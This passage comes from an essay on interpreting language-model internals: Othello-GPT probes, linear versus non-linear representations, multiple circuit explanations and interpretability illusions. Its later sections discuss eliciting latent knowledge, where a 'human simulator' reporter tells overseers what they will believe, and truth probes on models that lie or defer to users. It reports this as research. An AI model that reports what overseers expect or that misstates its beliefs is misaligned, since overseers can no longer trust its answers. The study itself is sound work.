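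Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Suppose a square holds a black disc and the next move leaves it alone:

| Whose turn it is | Disc on the square | Label by color | Label by owner |
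|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Black | "black" | "mine" |
| White's | The same black disc | "black" | "yours" |

The disc's label by owner has changed even though the disc has not, and the label will change again on the next move. Linear probes for these labels did slightly better than the non-linear probes for color.

| Probe | Accuracy in the first layer tested | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
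| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe can succeed with one pair of labels and fail with the other because of how the labels are related algebraically. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *c* be 1 for black and −1 for white. Then *c* = *m* × *t*. If the network stores *m* and *t* along separate directions, a linear probe for color needs numbers *p*, *q* and *r* that make *pm* + *qt* + *r* positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

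A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1. So *p* + *q* + *r* and −*p* − *q* + *r* must both be positive, and adding them shows that *r* is positive. A disc is white when *m* and *t* differ, so *p* − *q* + *r* and −*p* + *q* + *r* must both be negative, which makes *r* negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a non-linear one can compute the product of *m* and *t*. A linear probe can still detect empty squares, which make up about half of all squares over a game. If it detected those and labeled the rest black or white at random, it would be right about three-quarters of the time, as the probe in the table was.

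Both teams also tested whether the network used this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe decoded a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues instead added the vector for "mine" or "yours" and got 0.10 errors, against 2.72. When they added the vector for "empty" to erase a disc, they got 0.02. Researchers can therefore both read and change the board linearly in this network, and the network uses the changed information to predict moves.

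### Whether the network represents ownership or color

The interventions on Othello-GPT do not show that it represents who owns each disc rather than what color the disc is, because on Black's turn, making an opponent's disc "mine" is the same change as making a white disc black. Since non-linear probes can recover the colors, the activations must also carry information about whose turn it is. Given the turn, each disc's owner determines its color and vice versa, so the two descriptions of the whole position are true in the same circumstances. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of redescription a *translation*, which describes one system using different variables without losing any information.

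The success of the linear probes instead shows how the network divides up the information, which matters for predicting the effects of interventions. Suppose researchers could change only the network's information about whose turn it is. If the network worked from colors, it should start predicting moves for the other player, but if it worked from ownership, its predictions might not change at all, because the legal moves depend only on which discs are the current player's. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that the network works from ownership. Certain attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's, and so switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

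An interpreter could take this as a reason to attribute the belief "this disc is mine" rather than "this disc is black". But these contents were never tied in the sense that troubled Lewis, because one is true and the other false whenever it is White's turn. That is why relabeling the data could make such a difference to the probes.

### What later Othello experiments found

Later studies mostly confirmed the linear result, but they also showed that the board can be readable from a network's activations without the network using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of different sizes and intervened on one layer at a time. They found that the linear board representation affected predictions only in certain layers, beginning about halfway through the network. Millière and Buckner note that shallow networks failed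 to make causal use of the board.

Even the original network does not always work out the board first. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, possibly because most empty squares are legal moves when few remain, so the network can find them by a simpler route. Yet changing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the intervention. The network may run more than one procedure for the same task.

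Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the procedures in individual neurons. They fitted a short list of rules to each neuron, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine". The rules explained most of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons they studied in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons for a particular pattern that makes a move legal. Away from the center of the board, the move's probability fell below one percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76 percent where a different pattern did. The difference is tenfold, but in most cases the network could still find the move another way.

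Singh and colleagues described the board to their rule-finder only in terms of "mine" and "yours", so they did not test whether colors would have worked just as well. Colors would certainly have made the rules longer, because "yours, then mine" becomes "white, then black, on Black's turn, or black, then white, on White's turn".

Other kinds of network also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and Llama 2, on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. In the best cases they matched the models with 99 percent accuracy, even without specifying which activations corresponded. So the linear structure is probably not specific to one network.

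A network can still do well on such tests when its predictions don't depend only on the board position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two different openings led to the same position, that network could predict a move after one opening but not after the other. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the original network could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move broke. They left it to later work to test whether changing that information would make the network break the rules.

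### Why a network might prefer linear information

The case for linearity starts from how transformers are built. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the current activations, *w · h* + *b*, and then applies a non-linear function. If the network stores a feature along a direction, one neuron can detect it in a single step, and another neuron can detect a different combination of features from the same activations. Nanda and colleagues suggest this may be why linear representations arise.

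In Othello-GPT, for example, finding the legal moves requires knowing which discs belong to the current player. If the network stored colors instead, it would have to combine each disc's color with whose turn it is, and the algebra above shows that a weighted sum cannot do this. Storing ownership saves that work on every square, so it is not very surprising that training led to that representation.

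Researchers have also proved that training language models encourages linear structure, but only in the last layer, where the model scores each possible next token by taking weighted sums of its activations. Lee and colleagues object to using these proofs to justify linear methods in earlier layers. Experiments usually find the clearest linear information in the middle layers, which the proofs don't cover, and nobody has a good explanation for this yet.

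The argument from design also supports a looser restriction than linearity. Each layer of a transformer contains a block that takes weighted sums, applies a non-linear function, and takes weighted sums again. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe had the same form, so if such a probe can find the colors, one of the network's own blocks could find them in the next step. We might therefore allow any map that the rest of the network would be powerful enough to compute. In the last layer, this would permit only linear maps. But in the first layer, the rest of the network does nearly the whole task, so we would be allowing the maps we wanted to exclude, which could do nearly the whole task themselves.

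The architecture gives us a good reason to look for linear information first, because a network can use it with the least computation. A network can still use non-linear information, though, and networks with other designs may be able to use other codes with just as little computation.

### Onions, circles and helices

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found one such code in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. Some of the networks they trained to repeat a sequence stored the item at each position at a different scale, a little like storing 3, 5 and 2 as the single number 3.52. Someone who knows the code can recover all three digits, but no linear probe can read the middle one, because it climbs from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0 as the number rises from 3 to 4.

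This refutes the strong hypothesis, at least for networks of that type. Such networks contain gates that multiply one signal by another, so they can easily shrink or enlarge what they have stored. Considering only linear maps would have missed a code that suited the network well.

The usual counterexamples to linearity in language models are circles. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that models such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a ring. Yao and colleagues argue that this is compatible with linearity if a feature can occupy more than one dimension, because the ring lies in a flat plane. Reading the day is then a linear task, because if the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six.

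Adding a single fixed vector can't move every day forward by one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. We have to rotate the plane instead. The helix that language models use for addition also curves but fits inside a flat subspace of a few dimensions.

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, studied rotations of this kind in image-processing networks. As an object's hue moved around the color wheel, 84 to 88 percent of the change in the activations followed patterns that repeated once or twice per turn, in nearly the same planes for objects of different shapes. A single linear operation could not reliably turn one hue into another, although operations tailored to the starting hue could. An untrained network had this structure more strongly than a trained one, scoring 0.976 against 0.868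 on the same measure. Much of the structure therefore came from the images and the network's design, so a neat shape in the activations is weak evidence that a network has learned to represent anything.

Some information does not appear to have a linear form even when the model has clearly learned it. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to use a single linear map to get from a model's activations for one thing to its activations for a related thing. According to Lee and colleagues, this worked for relations between words that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. If beliefs had to have this linear form, the model would have beliefs about capitals but none about chief executives, although it can answer questions about both. It would be strange to deny the model a belief for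 this reason, especially since the difference seems to depend on how often people write the words together.

Whether anyone has found a non-linear variable that a pretrained language model uses depends on the definition of non-linear. If a variable counts as non-linear when no single direction carries it, the circles and helices qualify, because interventions show that models calculate with them. If the variable must lie outside every flat subspace of modest size, the clearest example is still the onion, which comes from small networks trained on an artificial task. Lee and colleagues list one finding in GPT-2 that fits neither a direction nor a curve, but their list does not record whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues cite newer counterexamples from 2026, including features spread across several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation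 in some settings. Neither survey's discussion of the hypothesis describes a clear case in a pretrained language model that meets the stricter definition.

### How linearity compares with naturalness

Nanda and colleagues give an example that connects linearity to Lewis's concern with naturalness. Suppose a network calculates the force of gravity between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. We could say that the neuron represents distance non-linearly, or that it represents squared distance linearly. The second description may seem more natural because the law of gravity uses squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

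Lewis would reject that conclusion, because he thought that real similarities among things make some properties more natural than others, regardless of the observer. But he would not need naturalness to settle this case. The distance is three meters in exactly the possible worlds where the squared distance is nine square meters, so on his account of content the two descriptions attribute the same belief. We also should not assume that a state represents whatever it varies linearly with. If a thermometer's tube narrows toward the top, the mercury rises further per degree at higher temperatures, but we can still use it to measure temperature by spacing the marks unevenly.

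The two standards can also conflict. If "black" and "white" are our basic words, then "mine" means "black on Black's turn, or white on White's turn". If "mine" and "yours" are basic, then "black" means "mine on Black's turn, or yours on White's turn". Green and grue are related in the same way. Lewis would break the symmetry by asking which things really are alike. Two black discs resemble each other whoever's turn it is, and a disc does not change when the turn passes, so color looks like the more natural property. But linearity favors ownership, because the network's next calculation depends on it.

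One could reply that the discs in 20 million computer-generated games never had a color and that "black" only names the side that moves first, in which case it is unclear which property is more natural. Either way, linearity ranks properties by how easily a particular network can use them, and the ranking might differ for a network with another design or task. This is a good standard for vehicles, but Lewis's standard applies to contents and is meant to be the same for every thinker.

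*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that raises a further doubt about using linearity to break ties. If two models always assign the same probabilities to the next token, then under certain conditions a linear property holds in both or in neither. Under those conditions, linear evidence can't distinguish two models that behave identically. The conditions can't hold everywhere if networks with the same outputs can differ internally as much as Sutter and colleagues' two logical networks did. But linear structure may sometimes be a consequence of a model's behavior rather than additional evidence about the model.

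Even where linear structure provides evidence that behavior doesn't, it cannot distinguish between contents that always coincide. As with Harding's three conditions, a probe for one content is also a probe for the other, so any direction, circle or plane that carries the first also carries the second.

In Othello-GPT, the same linear direction fits two contents: "this disc is mine" and "this disc is the color of the next one to be played". The second may be the better description, since Othello-GPT plays both sides and owns no discs, but the probes and interventions support both equally. Likewise, a direction for whether Paris is the capital of France would fit a belief about whether a careful expert would assert that it is, if the two always matched. Linearity would give both contents the same score, while Lewis's measure could at least rank them if one had a shorter definition.

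## Whether internal evidence picks out a single mechanism

If we accept only simple alignment maps, we can no longer match every algorithm to every network, but more than one algorithm might still match the same network. The tie between two belief attributions would then become a tie between two mechanisms, and a researcher who knew every activation would still need another reason to choose between them. We could measure how often this happens in networks small enough to search completely by counting the algorithms that match each one.

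### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They asked whether researchers' usual standards would leave only one explanation of how each network did this. An explanation has to say which algorithm the network runs and which parts of the network run it, and researchers usually start with one and then look for the other.

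Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the ones that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the neuron's activation was above some threshold when the gate's output was true and below it otherwise. Other researchers propose an algorithm first and then try to locate it in the network. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried to match each step of an algorithm to a group of neurons and kept the matches with a perfect IIA.

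They found this many explanations in one XOR network with three neurons in each of its two hidden layers:

| Stage | What passed |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit | 85 circuits |
| Interpret it | About 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all |
| Propose an algorithm | Both of the two algorithms they tried |
| Locate it | 159 matches between those algorithms and the neurons |

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than two percent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

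The number of explanations depended somewhat on training. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had fewer spare neurons. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but it raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

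### How two neurons can swap jobs

For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Both of its first-layer neurons are most active when neither input is true, less active when one is, and least active when both are. Each neuron represents "not both" if we put its threshold between the lowest and middle levels, or "neither" if we put it between the middle and highest levels.

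| True inputs | "Not both" | "Neither" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No |
| One | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No | No |

XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit needs one neuron for each condition. In twelve of the interpretations, the first neuron represents "not both" and the second represents "neither", and in the other twelve the neurons swap roles.

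Some of the interpretations differ even less. In one, a second-layer neuron is active when "not both" is false. In another, it is active when "not both" and "neither" are *both* false. These gates disagree only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true. No input can produce that combination, because both inputs would have to be true and also both false, just as no input could reveal whether a model adds or quadds beyond its limit. Here, though, researchers could set the two neurons to that combination directly and see what the next neuron does.

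The enormous counts for interpreted circuits are therefore partly due to a weak standard, which covers only what happens on ordinary inputs. The algorithm-first strategy uses interventions and left far fewer possibilities in the same network, where only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed. In every match, the same neuron represented "both" or its opposite, so the interventions determined which neuron had which role.

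The four surviving formulas are quite similar. One is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". These two match the same neurons, but with true and false reversed. The other two add a redundant step. Each formula matches the network in more than one way, because two neurons encode whether at least one input is true. In this network, interventions resolved the more serious ties and left those due to relabeling, redundancy and duplication.

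### Many circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They studied how the model finishes sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, and each preferred the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections. None of the three was indispensable, because the researchers could remove any one and still find other good circuits.

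Chen and colleagues conclude that neither large circuit is *the* mechanism for the task. But a circuit that can do the task alone may not be what the whole network relies on. When they switched off only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 percent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. So the second circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence of what it contributes when the rest of the network is running.

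Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found only in the circuits for one kind usually helped with the other too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two different rules, and confirmed that their tests could detect a real difference. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found with different analysis choices were not interchangeable. We therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing, because we can't tell from how much they overlap.

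Having several alternative mechanisms may partly be a sign that the model is unsure of its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions that lead from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of twelve neurons from a question about the main character often changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation, but it makes sense that more groups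 of neurons can change an answer when the model's preference for it is weak.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Interventions can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network that simply copies its input. It has three neurons. The first and third receive the input *x*, and the second is always 0:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *h*<sub>2</sub> + 1 × *h*<sub>3</sub>

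The first neuron is *disconnected*, because it has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third passes the input on.

Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and we want the network to behave as though the input were 5. We could copy the third neuron's activation from a run on 5. We could also copy the *sum* of the first two neurons from that run and leave their difference alone. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second intervention produces the right output without changing the third neuron, which normally determines it. It uses the variation in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

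Makelov and colleagues found signs of the same effect in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, once in a layer that earlier work suggested was unimportant for this task and once in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds to. They then patched each direction with and without the part that later weights ignore.

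| What they replaced | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the layer has a large effect, but replacing the whole layer does not. This is suspicious, as is the fact that most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that should make no difference. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect when that part is removed. Makelov and colleagues also showed that edits like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can work by activating a dormant pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

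### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the effect is simply a fact about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test for the illusion would rule out good explanations. When they removed the ignored part of the third neuron's direction in the small network, the patched output was only 1.8 instead of 5, even though this neuron is the genuine route.

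That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than unit length. If we rescale it, as we should when patching along a direction, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the suspicious direction, because what remains after we remove the ignored part points the same way in both cases. So the test doesn't wrongly reject the genuine route, but in this network it doesn't distinguish that route from the suspicious one.

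A deeper difficulty is that the small network has no privileged set of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that we could rotate the axes so that the suspicious direction became a single neuron and took over the third neuron's role, and the words "dormant" and "disconnected" would then apply to other directions. They reply that in a real language model such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on assuming that the components are the right units for describing the network, much as Lewis's reply to the grue-speakers depends on assuming that "green" is a better basic word than "grue".

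The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard a success rate of 4 percent as a failure to find anything, since the model gets the task right over 90 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often contribute to one answer, so halving the preference matters even if the answer rarely changes. Wu and colleagues also criticize a separate experiment on factual recall because each direction came from a single pair of facts and might not work for others. But the groups got similar results when they repeated the search on the Mary and John task, with success rates of 70 to 75 percent in the residual stream and about 4 percent in the layer.

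The remaining dispute is mostly about what an intervention is supposed to show. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we can resolve it by saying what we want from an explanation, and note that the method Wu and colleagues defend does let us predict and control a network. But a belief attribution requires more than control, because a state that affects the model's answers only after researchers intervene can't explain the answers the model gives on its own.

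*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with that of replacing the entire state at the same place. If the direction has the larger effect, this suggests that the intervention has produced something the network does not do by itself. By this measure, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept is questionable, because replacing the whole residual stream changed only 54.8 percent of answers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary independently of each other, rather than choosing directions for their effect on the output. This should exclude the combination of directions that causes the problem.

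### When the variables are identifiable

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data could in principle determine it uniquely, given certain assumptions. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) ask when the variables in an algorithm are identifiable if nobody has proposed the algorithm in advance. In their model, each variable summarizes one group of neurons and influences another group. To identify these connections, they assume that every variable has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds only into it and at least one that it alone influences.

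Even then, the variable's values are not identifiable, because we can relabel them however we like and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. If we also assume that each variable is a weighted sum of neurons, we can only rescale or shift its values. But rescaling includes multiplying by a negative number, so the theorem does not determine which end of the scale means "true". In simulations, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.83 with the real ones when at least some relationships were linear, and 0.63 when none were.

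*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, from October 2026, considers variables that occupy a *block* of several coordinates. Two networks might store the same concept in the same block but use different axes inside it. The paper proves that any reversible change within the blocks, such as a change of axes, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks, as long as we track where each block went. Any change outside this class breaks at least one abstraction.

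Mixing two blocks can make an intervention on one depend on the other. Suppose a network stores two variables that are each 0 or 1, and we replace the first with a record of whether the two differ. To set the original first variable to 0, we have to copy the second variable into the new one, so the value we write depends on the current state. The colors and owners of Othello discs are related in this way, since converting one into the other requires knowing whose turn it is.

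The guarantee holds only if someone has already supplied the blocks, the concepts they correspond to, and an exact causal abstraction. The network must also be deterministic, and interventions must replace whole blocks. In an experiment with artificial data, the researchers trained a reference network and ten others, but only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. Interventions carried over to those four with little error, though the networks' design matched the process that generated the data. We can therefore use the theorem to decide which differences between representations to ignore once we have the right blocks, but not to find those blocks.

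Many researchers look for features with *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues explain that the combination is unique if the items point in sufficiently different directions, but that this condition probably fails in language models. Retraining the model to fit a fixed dictionary might solve this, but we would then learn about the retrained model and not necessarily the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem yet shows that the recovered features are the unique and complete set a model uses.

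### How to respond to several explanations

We could accept all the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar view and proposes judging explanations by how well they help us predict and control a system. This suits engineers, but it leaves an interpreter who wanted the mechanism to break a tie in the same position as Dennett, with several useful descriptions and no fact that favors one.

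The opposite response is to prefer the simplest explanation. This comes closest to Lewis's preference for natural contents, but as with measuring naturalness by length of definition, the ranking depends on which logical operations we treat as basic. We also have to choose a level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that if we may describe each network at any level, all networks with the same behavior count as having the same interpretation. Even with these choices fixed, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

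Stability is a less arbitrary standard, but what it shows depends on whether we hold the network constant. Makou and colleagues suggest searching the same network several times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the searches. This reduces accidents of the search without assuming that networks prefer simple mechanisms. Stability across *training runs* doesn't show which mechanism a particular network uses, because training can produce a clock network on one run and a pizza network on another. A clock network would still be a clock network even if most runs produced pizza networks. Lewis would still have been interested in what most of the networks do, since he thought that a state gets its content from its typical role in a kind, but this is a preference for what is typical rather than what is natural.

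Agreement between independent methods can support a mechanism without any prior preference among mechanisms, provided that the methods could have disagreed. Two methods that both assume linear maps may agree because of that assumption. A useful check is to apply the same analysis to a network that cannot have the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for example, describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. Where several pathways can each produce the same answer, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. It is best to try these first, because they may show that two explanations were never tied. If a tie remains, we must either use some preference among mechanisms or accept that there is more than one.

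### Whether several mechanisms mean several beliefs

Someone may remember from both a map and a song that Paris is the capital of France. If she forgot the song, she would still know it from the map. We would say she has one belief and two ways of retrieving it. Likewise, two circuits that carry the same content give us no reason to attribute two beliefs to a network, however little they overlap.

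The two orders for "not both" and "neither" differ because they assign different contents to the same neuron. If no intervention had separated them, Lewis's more cautious option would have been to credit the network only with what all the best interpretations share. On all of them, the output represents whether exactly one input is true. The network would then have a determinate answer, but there would be no fact about which steps led to it. An interpreter who cares only about the answer could ignore the difference between the two orders.

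Multiple mechanisms create a problem for attributing beliefs when each supports a different content for the same answer. One pathway might carry information about a city and another about what people have written, and either could be enough to make the model say "Paris". It would then be a mistake to ask which pathway corresponds to the model's one real belief, because the model might have both beliefs. An experiment that found only one pathway would miss the other.

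## Whether internals can separate belief in a claim from belief that people assert it

When AI safety researchers looked for ways to train systems to answer questions that nobody can check, they encountered a practical version of the tie between believing that Paris is the capital of France and believing that people say it is.

### Two reporters that agree on every training example

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what a camera in the vault will show if the system carries out a given plan. Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict what the camera will show, the predictor has to work out, somewhere in its internal states, what the thief will do. But people who watch the predicted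 video will see a diamond and approve the plan.

The proposed remedy is to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two different reporters would answer perfectly in all these cases. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor's states imply about the diamond and reports it. A *human simulator* uses those states only to reconstruct the video, then works out what a person watching it would conclude. People can't add training examples that separate the two, because when the camera fools them, they give the wrong label. If a few of these wrong labels get into the training data, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator does.

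The two reporters give different answers when the thief succeeds, and anyone who opened the vault could see which was right, so they are not permanently tied in Lewis's sense. The predictor can compute both where the diamond is and what people will think. The open question is which of these the reporter's answers are based on. A language model could likewise have information about both Paris and what people say about Paris, and training that rewards answers based on either.

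Penalizing complicated reporters during training would favor the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours. But that mapping gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. Suppose that simulating a person takes a million lines of code. If the predictor represents the world in terms of diamonds and rooms, a translator might need only a thousand lines. If it represents the world in terms of atoms, picking out a diamond might take ten million, and the penalty would then favor the human simulator.

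Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. They also consider penalizing reporters that depend on the last steps of the predictor's computation, since the predictor generates the video last. But a careful thief might tamper with the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict either what will happen or what people will believe would answer that the diamond is safe.

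A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also gives a counterexample to this, in which a reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. These counterexamples show that none of the penalties guarantees a direct translator, but they don't show that training would produce a human simulator.

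Like linearity, the simplicity of a reporter depends on the particular network, so it can conflict with Lewis's standard. *The diamond is in the vault* may be a more natural content than *people will think the diamond is in the vault* but still take longer to read out of the network.

### Truth and expectation in larger models

Researchers have looked for representations of truth inside language models by training probes on statements known to be true or false. It is hard to find statements that separate truth from other things the probe might detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used statements that separate truth from what a user expects to hear, and tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They scored each probe by how often it ranked an honest statement above a dishonest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

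They began with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these generally worked on the others. They then built two harder datasets. For the first, they asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. For the second, they told the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and followed this with true and false statements. They labeled the true statements as the lies, because the user now expects falsehoods.

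The probes for ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 on both. With the labels used in the second test, a probe for literal truth would rank nearly every pair the wrong way round and score close to 0, while a probe for what the user expects would score close to 1. So a probe that looked like a truth detector on ordinary statements tracked neither truth nor expectation after a one-sentence instruction. A probe trained on the pretending dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it ranked false statements above true ones about 72 percent of the time. This suggests it had partly learned literal truth, with the labels reversed.

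Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets, and it did well on every one. They conclude that the model has a general truth direction. But this direction cannot simply track literal truth, because the probe has to classify a true statement as honest in ordinary conversation and as a lie when the model is pretending. The direction may track whether a statement fits what the conversation calls for, which is one of the rivals to truth. Or it may combine several directions that the model uses in different situations, as Ying and colleagues suggest. Interventions on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, favor the second possibility. Shifting activations along directions for particular domains made correct answers about 5 percent more likely relative to wrong ones on average, while shifting them along the general direction made correct answers about 7 percent less likely. These effects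 are small, but they give little reason to think that the model uses the general direction to answer factual questions.

The result about suggested answers has another possible explanation. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its real belief and its switch to the suggested answer as a lie. But people often change their minds when a mathematician tells them they have made a mistake, and the model may have done the same. On these cases, the score of a probe trained on four of the five kinds of truth fell from 0.74 before chat training to 0.62 afterward. Either the model became more dishonest in a way the probe could not detect, or it became more willing to defer to users.

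Common opinion is easier to separate from truth, because people share many false beliefs. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied claims such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney" in eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes detected popular misconceptions far better than measures based on the models' outputs, but did no better on standard questions. We would expect this pattern if the activations contained information about what is true even where the models tend to repeat what people say. *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions a related result by Mallen and Belrose, who used probes to recover correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. However, Cho and colleagues found that a probe did little better than guessing on new datasets until they trained it on several at once, so although information about truth was present in each case,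 it did not obviously take the same form.

### Negated statements and likely text

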